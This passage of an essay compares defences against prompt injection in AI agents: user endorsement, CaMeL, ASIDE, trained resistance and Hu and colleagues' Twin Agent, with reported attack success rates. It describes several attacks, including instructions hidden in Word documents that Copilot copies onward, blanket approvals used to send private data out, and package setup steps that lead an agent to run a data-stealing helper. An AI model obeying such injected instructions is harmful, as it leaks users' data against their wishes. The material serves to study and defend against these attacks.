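The closest counterpart to an unsafe block is a person's decision to override the tags. In Prudentia, a user can endorse an untrusted text, which the system then treats as trusted. If a harmless email contains a to-do list with ten items, the user can endorse the email once instead of approving ten separate actions. An expert can review an unsafe block before anyone runs the program, but a user endorses an email in the middle of their work and may not have read all of it.

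Kolluri and colleagues assume that people would stop any malicious action they were asked to approve, but most testers in Anthropic's study of auto mode did not. The wording of the request matters too. Dongol shows that if someone approves the next email whatever it contains, an injection can use that approval to send private data. Approving the exact message prevents this.

Developers can adopt separation gradually. CaMeL works with existing models, so a company could use it for paying invoices and leave other work to an ordinary agent. Red Hat's *Beyond guardrails* (2026) is less optimistic about a related design, in which the reading model may pass on only values of approved types and no free text, because each application needs its own version. This makes the design hard to build into a common platform.

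Partial adoption also has a risk like that of mixing Rust with C. Willison describes an attack by Håkon Måløy in which instructions hidden in a Word document make Microsoft's Copilot copy them into the next document it helps write. If a protected agent trusted everything in the user's files, it would trust the attacker's text too. To prevent this, the tags would have to stay with the text as it moves from one program to the next.

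A closer equivalent of a memory-safe language might be a model that keeps instructions and data apart internally. Pant and colleagues' impossibility result doesn't apply to models that process the two in separate encoders. Red Hat describes a smaller step called ASIDE, which applies a fixed rotation to the list of numbers that represents each data token. Attackers can't fake the rotation by typing, as they can a text marker, because the application decides which text counts as data. But developers still have to train the model to treat rotated text differently, so ASIDE makes the label more reliable without guaranteeing that the model will treat the labeled text as data.

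### Training, design or both

Kolluri and colleagues argue that security should come from design, because critical applications cannot rely entirely on defences that work only most of the time. Willison similarly wrote in 2025 that in application security "99% is a failing grade". The best reason for this view is that a guarantee by design also covers attacks that nobody has thought of.

Ma and colleagues' tests support it. A language model improved its injections knowing only which earlier ones had succeeded. PIGuard, a filter, had blocked every fixed attack on an agent running on GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of the improved attacks got through. Of the five defences that had kept the success rate of fixed attacks on this agent near zero, only Progent, which limits the agent's tool calls, did as well against the improved ones.

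There are still few adaptive tests of such designs. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) found that attack success stayed below 5% for one defence outside the model, but it describes its results as preliminary and leaves testing CaMeL to future work. An adaptive attacker can't change a CaMeL plan by persuading the model that reads untrusted data, but might find mistakes in the interpreter or the policies.

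Others expect open-ended agents to need trained resistance, because these agents have to act on what they read. Many people want general-purpose agents, but Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes researchers who say their secure designs deliberately prevent agents from "solving arbitrary tasks".

Hu and colleagues measured how much a strict separation can reduce an agent's ability to do its job. They gave agents 232 software bugs to fix, each described in a report that a stranger could have written. An unprotected agent running on GPT-5.2 fixed 61.2% of them. When the model that could edit the code received no information from the report, it fixed none. An agent that fixes bugs from such reports has to let a stranger's text influence its actions, so the defence has to rely partly on the model's judgement about which influence to accept.

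Anthropic relies heavily on learned defences for Claude Code. Cat Wu of Anthropic told Willison that almost everyone at the company used auto mode and that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Willison isn't convinced, and imagines a software package whose instructions tell the agent to download model files with a helper program before running the tests. The helper steals the user's data, but the instruction looks like ordinary setup. A fixed plan wouldn't help much either if the user had asked the agent to follow the package's instructions. Willison proposes running the agent where there is no valuable data to steal.

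Twin Agent, Hu and colleagues' own design, combines training with separation. An exploring agent reads the bug report but can't change anything. A second agent can edit the code but never sees the report, only short hints about what to do next. Hu and colleagues observed that attacks on the strongest recent models tend to need long texts, so they limited each hint to 100 characters and had a detector check it. The strongest reason for combining the two defences is that training makes short injections unlikely to work, while separation keeps long ones from reaching the agent that can act.

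This worked much better than complete separation. Twin Agent fixed 62.5% of the bugs, slightly more than the unprotected agent, at about twice the cost. On AgentDojo it completed 62.9% of tasks, about as many as without protection, but its completion rate on the tasks set in Slack fell from 90.5% to 66.7%.

The researchers then attacked the system using knowledge of its design. In separate tests, the exploring agent passed on the attacker's hint every time. In the full runs, the detector let at least one malicious hint through in 57 of the 232 tasks, and the second agent carried out the attack in 11, or 4.7%. When the researchers repeated those 11 tasks five times each, no attack succeeded, so the earlier successes were probably due to chance. An attacker who can file unlimited bug reports may still eventually succeed.
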